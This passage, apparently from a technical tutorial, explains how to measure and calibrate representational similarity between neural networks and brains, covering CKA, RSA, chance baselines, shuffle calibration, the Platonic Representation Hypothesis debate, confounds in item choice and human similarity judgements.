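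The comparison is most useful when it disagrees with the geometric score. If CKA is low but the decisions agree, it makes sense to recalculate CKA without the items farthest from the centre, and to try RSA with ranks. A large rise would point to outliers. If CKA is high but the decisions differ, the Procrustes distance may reveal a difference that CKA missed. In one of Cloos and colleagues' datasets, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

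A similarity score is especially suspect if it was used as a training target. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes an attempt to make representations of neural data from different subjects more alike by adding CKA to the training objective. CKA rose within the training batches. But as the weight on the CKA term increased from 0 to 30, agreement between subjects on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and classification accuracy also fell slightly. Anyone assessing a model trained this way should use a different measure, on items not used in training, and also test what the model does.

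## Correcting for similarity that arises by chance

A CKA of 0.5 could mean that two networks arrange their items in moderately similar ways, or that they have nothing in common. On many measures, unrelated representations score well above zero, and this chance baseline depends on the number of items and dimensions. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing what two unrelated representations would score in the same comparison.

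### Why random numbers score above zero

Suppose two systems each assign d numbers to each of n items, drawing every number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA compares the systems' tables of inner products, K and L, and we can estimate its value with a rough calculation.

1. An item's inner product with itself is its squared length, which is close to d. Each table has n of these entries, all on the diagonal.
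2. The inner product of two different items is 0 on average, and its square is d on average. Each table has about n² of these entries.
3. When we multiply matching entries of K and L and add the products, those for different items nearly cancel, because they are positive as often as negative. The diagonal contributes nd².
4. The sum of the squared entries of either table is about nd² + n²d.

CKA is therefore about nd²/(nd² + n²d), which simplifies to d/(n + d). This is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n. The whole score comes from the diagonals, which contain only each item's similarity to itself.

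*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version for systems of different widths, √(d₁/(n + 1 + d₁) × d₂/(n + 1 + d₂)). With 720 images and a 512-dimensional network layer, random numbers in place of a brain recording would score 0.30 if the recording had 200 measurement points and 0.55 if it had 2,000. Someone comparing two brain regions could easily mistake this gap for a real difference between them.

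A network's width alone is a poor guide to its baseline, because real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling one system's items. The average is √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and D₁ and D₂ are the two representations' participation ratios, the estimate of effective dimension used earlier. With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, the baseline is 0.80 for random numbers but only 0.05 for two representations with participation ratios of 50.

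The inflation also affects representations that are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that when two systems share part of a random signal, their CKA approaches 1 as the dimensions increase, however weak the shared part is. If the true CKA is 0.25, the calculation above gives a measured value of about 0.63 when d equals n and 0.92 when d is eight times n.

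The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If two systems are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 items, the expected score is 0.0098, regardless of the number of dimensions. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random data, RSA also stayed near zero, while the Procrustes and CKA scores rose with width.

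### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 scores would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4.

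Layers of the same network resemble each other, so searching M pairs of layers in real networks amounts to fewer than M independent tries. Gröger and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that the expected maximum score is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the mean score of unrelated layers, σ describes the spread of those scores and C is a constant. In their simulations with random layers, the best CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

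Layers with a higher effective dimension also get a higher CKA by chance, so a search for the highest score tends to select them. Larger language models usually have more and wider layers, so their scores can rise with size even if they have no more in common with the other network.

### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the diagonals cause the inflation in CKA, one remedy is to remove them. Debiased CKA does this in three steps.

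1. Set the diagonal entries of K and L to zero.
2. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the row sums of the two tables, and R and S their totals. Compute H(K, L) = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + RS/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σrᵢsᵢ/(n − 2). The last two terms centre the tables without bringing the diagonals back in.
3. Divide H(K, L) by √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)).

With debiasing, the average score over all shufflings is exactly zero, and single scores can be negative. Shi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the shuffled scores as √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is about 0.0014 for 1,024 items. The best of 1,600 independent tries would then be only about 0.005 above zero. Most of the inflation from a layer search with this many items must therefore come from unequal baselines, which debiasing removes.

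Debiasing doesn't help when there are very few items. In the earlier example of four items on a line, with the last one moved from 3 to 9, debiased CKA is 0.98 and ordinary CKA is 0.78. But the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.71, so neither number means much.

Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on brain recordings, which typically cover many measurement points but few images. They compared two image networks with recordings of people looking at pictures of objects, using 720 images for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As controls, they shuffled the recordings or replaced them with random numbers. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer even when the recordings no longer matched the images, and for MEG, the shuffled data scored as high as the real data. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls, slightly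 positive for the real functional MRI data, and zero for the real MEG data. A researcher who used only ordinary CKA could have described the MEG result as strong alignment.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure with a known maximum.

1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched items.
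2. Shuffle the items of one system so that they no longer match the other's, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the original score and the shuffled scores together. With 200 shuffles and a 5 per cent significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), or zero if this is negative. A perfect score remains perfect.
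5. Also report the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, when d equalled n, the measured value was 0.625 and the baseline was 0.5. With many items the threshold is close to the baseline, so the calibrated score is about (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Subtracting the baseline without rescaling would give only 0.125.

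If the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, the search for the best pair has to be repeated for each shuffle. One shuffles the items in the same way for every layer of one network, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and takes the maximum. The maxima from 200 or more shuffles set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best still inflates the result, because every pair is another chance for a score to exceed its threshold by luck.

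The correction takes little computation for measures based on tables of distances or inner products, since shuffling the items only reorders an existing table. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles of linear CKA in 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card.

The procedure assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two systems were unrelated, every way of pairing their items would be equally likely. Video frames violate this assumption. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly during a video can agree by accident, but shuffling single frames destroys the drift, so the threshold will be too low. Photographs that come in groups, such as ten pictures of each of 100 birds, cause similar problems. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence, either within groups or of whole groups. Shuffling within each bird's pictures tests whether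 the systems agree on differences between pictures of the same bird, while shuffling whole birds tests whether they agree on how the birds relate.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim to go through this calibration is that vision and language models measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways as they get larger (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). Huh and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

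Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. Each image–caption pair counted as one item, with a vision model processing the image and a language model processing the caption. Their main measure was the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10, taken from the best pair of layers, so the main evidence for their claim about distances in general concerned neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that Huh and colleagues had found only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA.

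Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). The number of dimensions ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times as many, so baselines could differ greatly. They ranked the language models by how well the models predict text and calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with this ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After calibration |
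|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These numbers describe whether similarity rises with capability, not how similar the models are. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the vision and language models do share some overall geometry. But the evidence that better language models share more of this geometry largely disappeared. Calibration had almost no effect on the neighbour trend, as expected, because the baseline is 0.0098 for every model. The results for video models were similar, although the neighbour trend appeared only with the larger encoders.

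### A narrower hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near which. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it. Agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the weaker Aristotelian one. Evidence of shared neighbours is therefore compatible with both hypotheses. The missing trend in calibrated CKA means that the Platonic hypothesis lacks support, but doesn't show that it is false.

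They also conclude that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence comes from CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which gives weight only to the smallest distances. After calibration, most model pairs showed no significant similarity. However, the uncorrected scores were close to 1 for any pair, because with such a narrow kernel nearly every item resembles only itself in both tables. This leaves little for the measure to compare, so the result is weak evidence that the local distances differ.

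### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the highest score across many layers can itself remove a trend. They found that the calibration threshold closely follows the highest baseline of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest score.

Suppose a small language model's best layer has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model, and a large language model's best layer has 0.36. Both layers have a baseline of 0.05, so the large model is clearly more similar to the vision model. But another layer in the small model has a baseline of 0.10, and another layer in the large model has a baseline of 0.20. If these higher baselines set the thresholds, the small model gets the higher calibrated score, with (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22 compared with (0.36 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.20 for the large model.

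Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA within four families of language models.

| Family | Uncorrected | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the highest baseline. When they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of each network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend, so the reversal in LLaMA-1 is better evidence about the method than about the models.

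This criticism makes the calibrated maximum a doubtful scale for comparing models of different sizes, though it doesn't invalidate the shuffling procedure as a test of whether any two layers are related. Debiased CKA should avoid the problem because its baseline is zero in every layer, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. That small change is hard to reconcile with Gröger and colleagues' table, in which the correlation for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

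The trends also depend on whether extreme activations are clipped, which is unrelated to chance. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling the vectors to length 1. With clipping, the BLOOMZ models' similarity to vision models in their middle layers rose with size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score after subtracting the chance average. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour trend, which remains after calibration, can reverse.

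### How much agreement is left

A score can be far above chance and still low. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured score rose from about 14 times the chance level to thousands of times. Yet in the larger collection, the two models disagreed on average on more than 99 per cent of an item's nearest neighbours. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

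Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1 per cent. When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the collection's size, the score stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models represent similar broad categories but organise the details differently, and that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is coarse. Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed k tests finer distinctions in a larger collection, and attribute at least part of the drop in score to this change of scale. Both accounts give reason not to interpret the original score as agreement on fine distinctions.

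Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the upward trend in similarity flattens among recent ones when capability is measured with reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. They too found that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. This gap is therefore better established than any trend towards closing it.

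### Noise in the training data and in the captions

Two networks can also differ because each learned from noisy data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. Their "sample size" is the number of training examples, not the number of items compared. They measured alignment by how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicts the ranking of distances in the other.

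For two networks with two linear layers each, they derived the correlation between what the networks learn. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio and α the number of training examples per input dimension. If α is above 1, the correlation is S/(S + 1/(α − 1)), and if α is below 1, it is αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)). With S = 5, this gives 0.36 for α = 0.5, zero for α = 1, 0.83 for α = 2 and 0.98 for α = 10. The correlation is lowest at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, including the noise. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar dip, and were less alike when more of their training labels were random.

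These are real differences between networks, so correcting for chance will not remove them. They complicate the Platonic argument, because cleaner or more plentiful data could raise similarity across a family of models. Similarity is not a reliable sign of quality either. In the linear network with α above 1, a higher signal-to-noise ratio made the representations more alike without reducing the error on new data. Umar and Laio studied small networks and only one kind of data at a time, so the size of this effect in vision and language models is unknown.

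Noise in the compared items lowers the score, the opposite of chance inflation. Captions are noisy because each mentions only some of what is in a picture, and another person would have written a different one. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, shows that measured linear CKA equals the CKA between the average representations of each scene, multiplied by a reliability factor for each system. For captions, the factor is ‖B‖/‖B + W/r‖, where B is the covariance of the averages across scenes, W is the covariance of single captions around their scene's average, and r is the number of captions averaged per scene. If W is a quarter of B, a true CKA of 0.5 is measured as 0.40 with one caption per picture and 0.48 with five.

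Kutlu estimated all the parts with debiased formulas, so that chance similarity would not distort the correction, and tested the method on 16 language models and a vision model. On 5,000 video clips, estimates from two captions per clip predicted the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004. The correction also changed the ranking of models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every language model with 7 billion parameters, but after the correction it fell behind the Pythia family on the video clips. It had led because it represented different captions of the same scene more consistently. In the Pythia family, uncorrected similarity fell as the models grew, largely because the larger models were less consistent in this way.

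The corrected score still depends on how people write captions. If all the annotators leave out the background, averaging more of their captions will not add it, and the score will measure how well the models agree on what people chose to mention.

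## Choosing the items to compare

Correcting a score for chance and noise doesn't remove the effect of which items were chosen. Suppose one system arranges animals only by size (small or large) and another only by habitat (land or water). Their agreement depends on which animals we test.

| Animals tested | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, hedgehog, dolphin, whale | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse, sardine, elephant, whale | −0.5 | 0 |

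In the top row, the small animals live on land and the large ones in water, so both systems produce the same distances. Adding a thousand more small land animals and large sea animals would not change the score. Shuffling wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the match is far better than chance.

The choice of items can also hide a difference. The two four-neuron codes for compass directions, described earlier, had a linear CKA of 0.82 when tested at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If we instead test them at 22.5, 112.5, 202.5 and 292.5 degrees, each input in both codes activates one neuron at 0.92 and a neighbouring one at 0.38. The two codes then have identical tables of inner products, so their CKA is 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that the choice of test inputs can mask or exaggerate such differences.

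Researchers decide which inputs to include before they compute any distances. They often group inputs too, for example by averaging the vectors for all photographs of dogs into one "dog" vector. They then apply a measure such as RSA, CKA or the Procrustes distance to the resulting items, so no property of the measure can correct a poor choice of items. Its invariances only determine which changes to a representation it ignores.

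### Vowels as an outside reference

If two sets of items give different scores, we don't know which score is closer to the truth. To find out, we need a target we can measure without the models. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski use the sounds of vowels as that target.

The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, largely determine which vowel we hear. They vary with the height of the tongue and how far back it is. Ordinary signal processing can measure both formants from a recording, which gives each vowel a position in a plane and a distance from every other vowel.

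Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings of people reading aloud in 15 languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. A separate program located the vowels. They represented the recordings in 27 ways and, for each representation, averaged all instances of a vowel category into one vector. They then used RSA to compare the cosine distances between these vectors with the distances in the formant plane. The table gives median scores over the 15 languages.

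| Representation | RSA score |
|---|---|
| The formant plane itself, as a control | 0.99997 |
| Pretrained speech and audio models (8) | 0.9003 |
| Descriptions of the sound spectrum, without training (3) | 0.8535 |
| Audio compression networks (4) | 0.8421 |
| Raw formant measurements (1) | 0.7571 |
| Speech networks with random weights (9) | 0.5024 |
| A vision model given pictures of the sound (2 versions) | 0.3298 |

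Untrained networks score 0.50, which makes a score of 0.90 less impressive. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore express every effect as a share of the range from 0.5024 to 0.99997. The pretrained models lead the spectral descriptions by 0.047, or 9.4 per cent of that range.

### How the choice of vowels changed the result

English has enough categories to test many alternative sets. Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random sets of each size and measured by how much HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, outperformed a standard spectral description.

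| Vowel categories in the set | Average lead | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

The number of categories barely affected the average lead, but the choice of categories changed the lead substantially. Two researchers who each picked five categories would get leads that differed by 0.146 on average, while the lead they were trying to measure was only 0.0545, so many of the sets probably put the spectral description ahead.

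Part of this variation comes from having only ten distances among five vowels, which makes any correlation unstable. The variation at 20 categories is small partly because any two sets of 20 out of 28 share at least 12 categories. Even with 14 categories, the leads at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 0.053, about as much as the lead itself. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the formant plane explained only about a tenth of the variation, so readers need the full list of categories.

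Merging categories changed the scores more systematically. Khaous and Wisniewski grouped the 28 English categories into 12. Both schemes are defensible, since linguists disagree on, for example, whether a long and a short vowel are one category or two. Merging raised scores by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations, but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The lead of a strong pretrained model over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Merging categories because the finer distinctions seem unreliable may therefore make weak models look better than they are.

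Researchers also often discard very short vowels, whose formants are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral description outperformed the pretrained model, changing the minimum reduced the gap from 0.047 to 0.002. They had expected to predict such effects by checking which vowels the rule removed most often. By that check, Russian should have been affected most, but it ranked fourth, and across languages the check's correlation with the effect was only 0.12. The only reliable way to find out what a rule does is to repeat the comparison with different rules.

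### Best layers and rankings

As the last section explained, reporting the best layer inflates a deep network's score. A spectral description has only one layer, so it gains nothing. Khaous and Wisniewski report that none of 32 paired comparisons survived when they used layers at the same relative depth, and they attribute 46 per cent of the networks' reported lead to the choice of layer. But they note that no baseline rivalled a trained speech model under either rule, so the result casts doubt on the size of the lead more than on its direction.

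In a test on dSprites, a set of computer-generated images with exactly known properties, the choice of layers did change whether ResNet-50 scored higher than raw pixels. ResNet-50 averaged 0.731 at its best layers and 0.605 at matched depth, while raw pixels scored 0.693.

Rankings were often more stable than the scores themselves. The table gives the correlation between the rankings before and after each choice changed.

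| What changed | Ranking of models | Languages ranked by average score | Languages ranked by pretrained model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum vowel length | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Which 14 English vowels | 0.93 | – | – |
| Which 5 English vowels | 0.54 | – | – |

Model rankings mostly stayed the same, except with five vowels. Including untrained networks as controls made the ranking easier, because they are so far behind the trained ones. Without them, the correlation for five vowels was only 0.31. Rankings of languages were much less stable, which weakens any claim that a model represents one language better than another.

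The items mattered more than the measure for the size of the lead, as the study's title suggests, but not generally for the order of the models. The lead stayed between 6.7 and 9.4 per cent of each measure's own range under RSA, CKA and Procrustes. In English, the RSA and Procrustes rankings had a correlation of 0.87, so switching between those measures changed the order more than choosing a different set of 14 vowels did.

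The exact figures may not apply outside this setting. The results for random sets and merging come from English alone, and the test of minimum lengths covered only eight representations. The formant plane is also a measurement, and a consistent error in it would go unnoticed. The plane describes only one property of speech, so a model could score badly against it and still represent other properties well.

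### When different features give matching distances

In the example of size and habitat, two systems had matching distances because the features they used were correlated in the test set. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a "mimic effect" and call a change in the score between test sets a "modulation effect".

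The first demonstration of both effects used points in a plane. One system compared points by straight-line distance and the other by angle. When the test set had clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the systems' similarity tables correlated strongly, because the clusters differed in both position and direction from the origin. When the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation was low, because their centres were still 9.9 apart but lay in the same direction.

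Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the same thing could happen in image networks.

1. They trained a network normally on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer.
2. They added one pixel to every image, at a position that gave away the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the normal network.
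3. They trained another network on these images. It classified them perfectly, but did no better than chance without the pixel, so it had learned to rely on the pixel alone.
4. They compared the two networks with RSA.

On images with the pixel, the score was close to the highest that any network could be expected to get. It was much lower for networks trained with pixels at positions unrelated to the category distances, and lower still for networks trained with positions negatively related to them. On images without the pixels, all these networks had low scores.

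A repeat of the experiment used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images in eight categories. The clue was now a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Networks that relied on the patch matched the distances in the macaque recordings about as well as normally trained networks did. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.38 for the difference. When the comparison used all 3,200 images separately, the patch networks scored higher than the normal ones.

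This set-up is artificial, because the monkeys saw the pictures without patches and Dujmović and colleagues fitted the positions of the patches to the monkeys' data. In their last experiment, they placed the clue pixels by category instead of using brain data. They put the pixels for people and animals near each other and farther from those for inanimate objects, and put the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. On 92 test images, networks trained with these pixels again matched recordings from human visual cortex about as well as normal networks did (p = 0.65). Networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Real features could have a similar effect, because a dog resembles a cat more than a ship in shape, colour and texture.

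These experiments don't show that such features produced any published match between networks and brains. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), argues that the datasets in current use probably contain such confounds. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found a related problem in the images from the macaque experiment. A good part of networks' success at predicting the monkeys' neural activity came from the backgrounds, not the objects. The prediction score doesn't compare distances, but researchers had used it to judge how well networks model object recognition.

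How much a confound matters depends on the claim. The claim that two systems place the tested items at similar distances can be true despite a confound, but it doesn't follow that the systems use the same features or would agree on other items. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised a similar objection in the 1990s. The supplement illustrates it with two people whose concepts of a dog differ but have matching positions. One person places dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and the other places them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness.

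Even when the items separate two features, one feature may influence the score more than the other. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an experiment with many small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Networks trained on the same two features should have been the most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. The RSA scores departed substantially from this pattern because the networks represented some features more strongly than others.

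### Subtracting a known confound

If researchers know which feature might be responsible for a match, they can try to subtract its effect. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the effect of similarity between the inputs. Photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar vectors in the early layers of any network, trained or not, which makes unrelated networks look alike.

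Let K₀ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs, and K the table for a network layer. The correction replaces K with

K − αK₀, where α = ΣK₀K / ΣK₀².

Both sums run over matching entries, and this value of α leaves the smallest possible remainder. Cui and colleagues apply the correction to both networks and then compute CKA or RSA from the remainders. (For CKA, they also remove negative eigenvalues.)

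As a simplified version of the correction, suppose we score two tables by the cosine between them. If each network's table has a cosine of r with the input table, and the networks' tables have a cosine of s with each other, the corrected score is (s − r²)/(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, a score of s = 0.81 falls to zero because the inputs account for all of it, while a score of s = 0.95 falls to 0.74.

In one example, Cui and colleagues made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to a trained network's weights. On 20 photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned one. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, the order one would expect.

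They also tested whether CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score identified all the trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 per cent of them, depending on how they had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4 per cent. The trained networks had learned from different image collections, so their deeper layers may really have differed.

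The correction also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect on the table. It works only for a confound that researchers can identify and measure. If size and habitat coincide for every animal in the test, subtracting size also removes habitat and leaves nothing to compare. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can fully remove unknown confounds from natural images. They recommend experiments that change one feature at a time.

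Subtracting input similarity also changes what the score measures. Two networks that both preserve the similarities between their inputs have matching distances, even if neither has learned anything interesting, and the subtraction removes that match from the score. Anyone testing whether distances match should therefore report the uncorrected score as well.

### From one dataset to another

Repeating a comparison on several datasets can show whether the result depends on one of them. In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another.

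The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that are unusually similar on one dataset therefore tend to be unusually similar on others, but their CKA scores can change considerably, especially for pairs with middling scores. In the later version of the paper, Ciernik and colleagues conclude that "pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another". This is a fair description of the scores, but it overstates how much their relative order changes.

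The relative order was most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. It was least consistent for models trained to classify labelled images, particularly when Ciernik and colleagues compared them with models trained on captioned images. They suggest that labels and captions lead models to specialise in certain categories. The evidence for this explanation is limited because models trained in different ways also tended to learn from different data. For example, only models trained on captions had used the largest collections.

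Whichever models were compared, similarity scores on an aircraft dataset and two medical datasets had low correlations with scores on most other datasets. Comparing two models on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to how similar they are on medical scans.

The dataset also affected whether similar models performed alike. On photographs of flowers, pairs of models with a higher CKA differed less in accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, this relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

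### What to report and what to vary

A report of a similarity score should list the items or categories compared, any that the researchers merged, and the rule for including inputs. It should also state which layers the researchers used and how they chose them. Several checks can then show how much the conclusion depends on these choices.

- Draw a few hundred random subsets of the items and report how often the conclusion keeps its direction. Each subset should contain an item only once, because duplicates add distances of zero.
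- Repeat the comparison with other inclusion rules and groupings that a reasonable researcher might have chosen.
- Compare deep networks at the same relative depth as well as at their best layers.
- Use at least one dataset of a different kind, and include items for which the suspected features don't go together.
- Check that the score can register a difference as small as the one reported. With five items and no ties, Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of about 0.012.
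- Compute very small distances in double precision. When Khaous and Wisniewski switched to it, one layer's score changed from 0.794 to 0.891, because rounding had scrambled the order of the smallest distances.

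## Comparing a model's distances with human judgements

Most people who say that a model's distances reflect meaning are claiming that the distances match human judgements of similarity, because no instrument can measure how far apart "knife" and "table" are in meaning. But these judgements depend on context and who is judging, and they don't always follow the rules for a distance. We therefore need to know what a set of judgements can determine before we score a model against it.

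### Whether human similarity behaves like a distance

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned each of the rules for a metric. One rule is that distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, and an ellipse more similar to a circle than a circle to an ellipse. Tversky attributed this to people using the more prominent item as the point of reference.

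Human similarity judgements may also violate the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and in 1977 Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia weren't similar at all. Tversky treats this only as a reason for doubt, because the inequality is about sums of distances, and judgements of "more similar" and "less similar" don't provide sums.

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, compares sets of features. If A and B are the features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

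θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose two countries share four features, the lesser-known country has two of its own and the better-known one has six, and all features are equally prominent. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarity of the lesser-known country to the better-known one is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, while the similarity in the other direction is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. The asymmetry disappears if α equals β. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are always symmetric, so neither can reproduce the asymmetry if each item has a single vector.

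The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made a more basic objection in a 1972 essay, published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). Any two things are alike in some respect, and counting the properties they share doesn't show which pairs are more alike. If every possible grouping of n things counts as a property, any two of them share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar. Someone has to decide which properties matter, and that depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the owners by destination.

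Goodman also showed that comparing things two at a time can hide what they have in common. Suppose one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Now suppose each disc is half red and half a colour that neither of the others has. Each pair still shares exactly one colour, so the pairwise similarities are the same, but now all three discs share red. It therefore isn't always possible to tell from a dissimilarity matrix whether a group of items shares a property.

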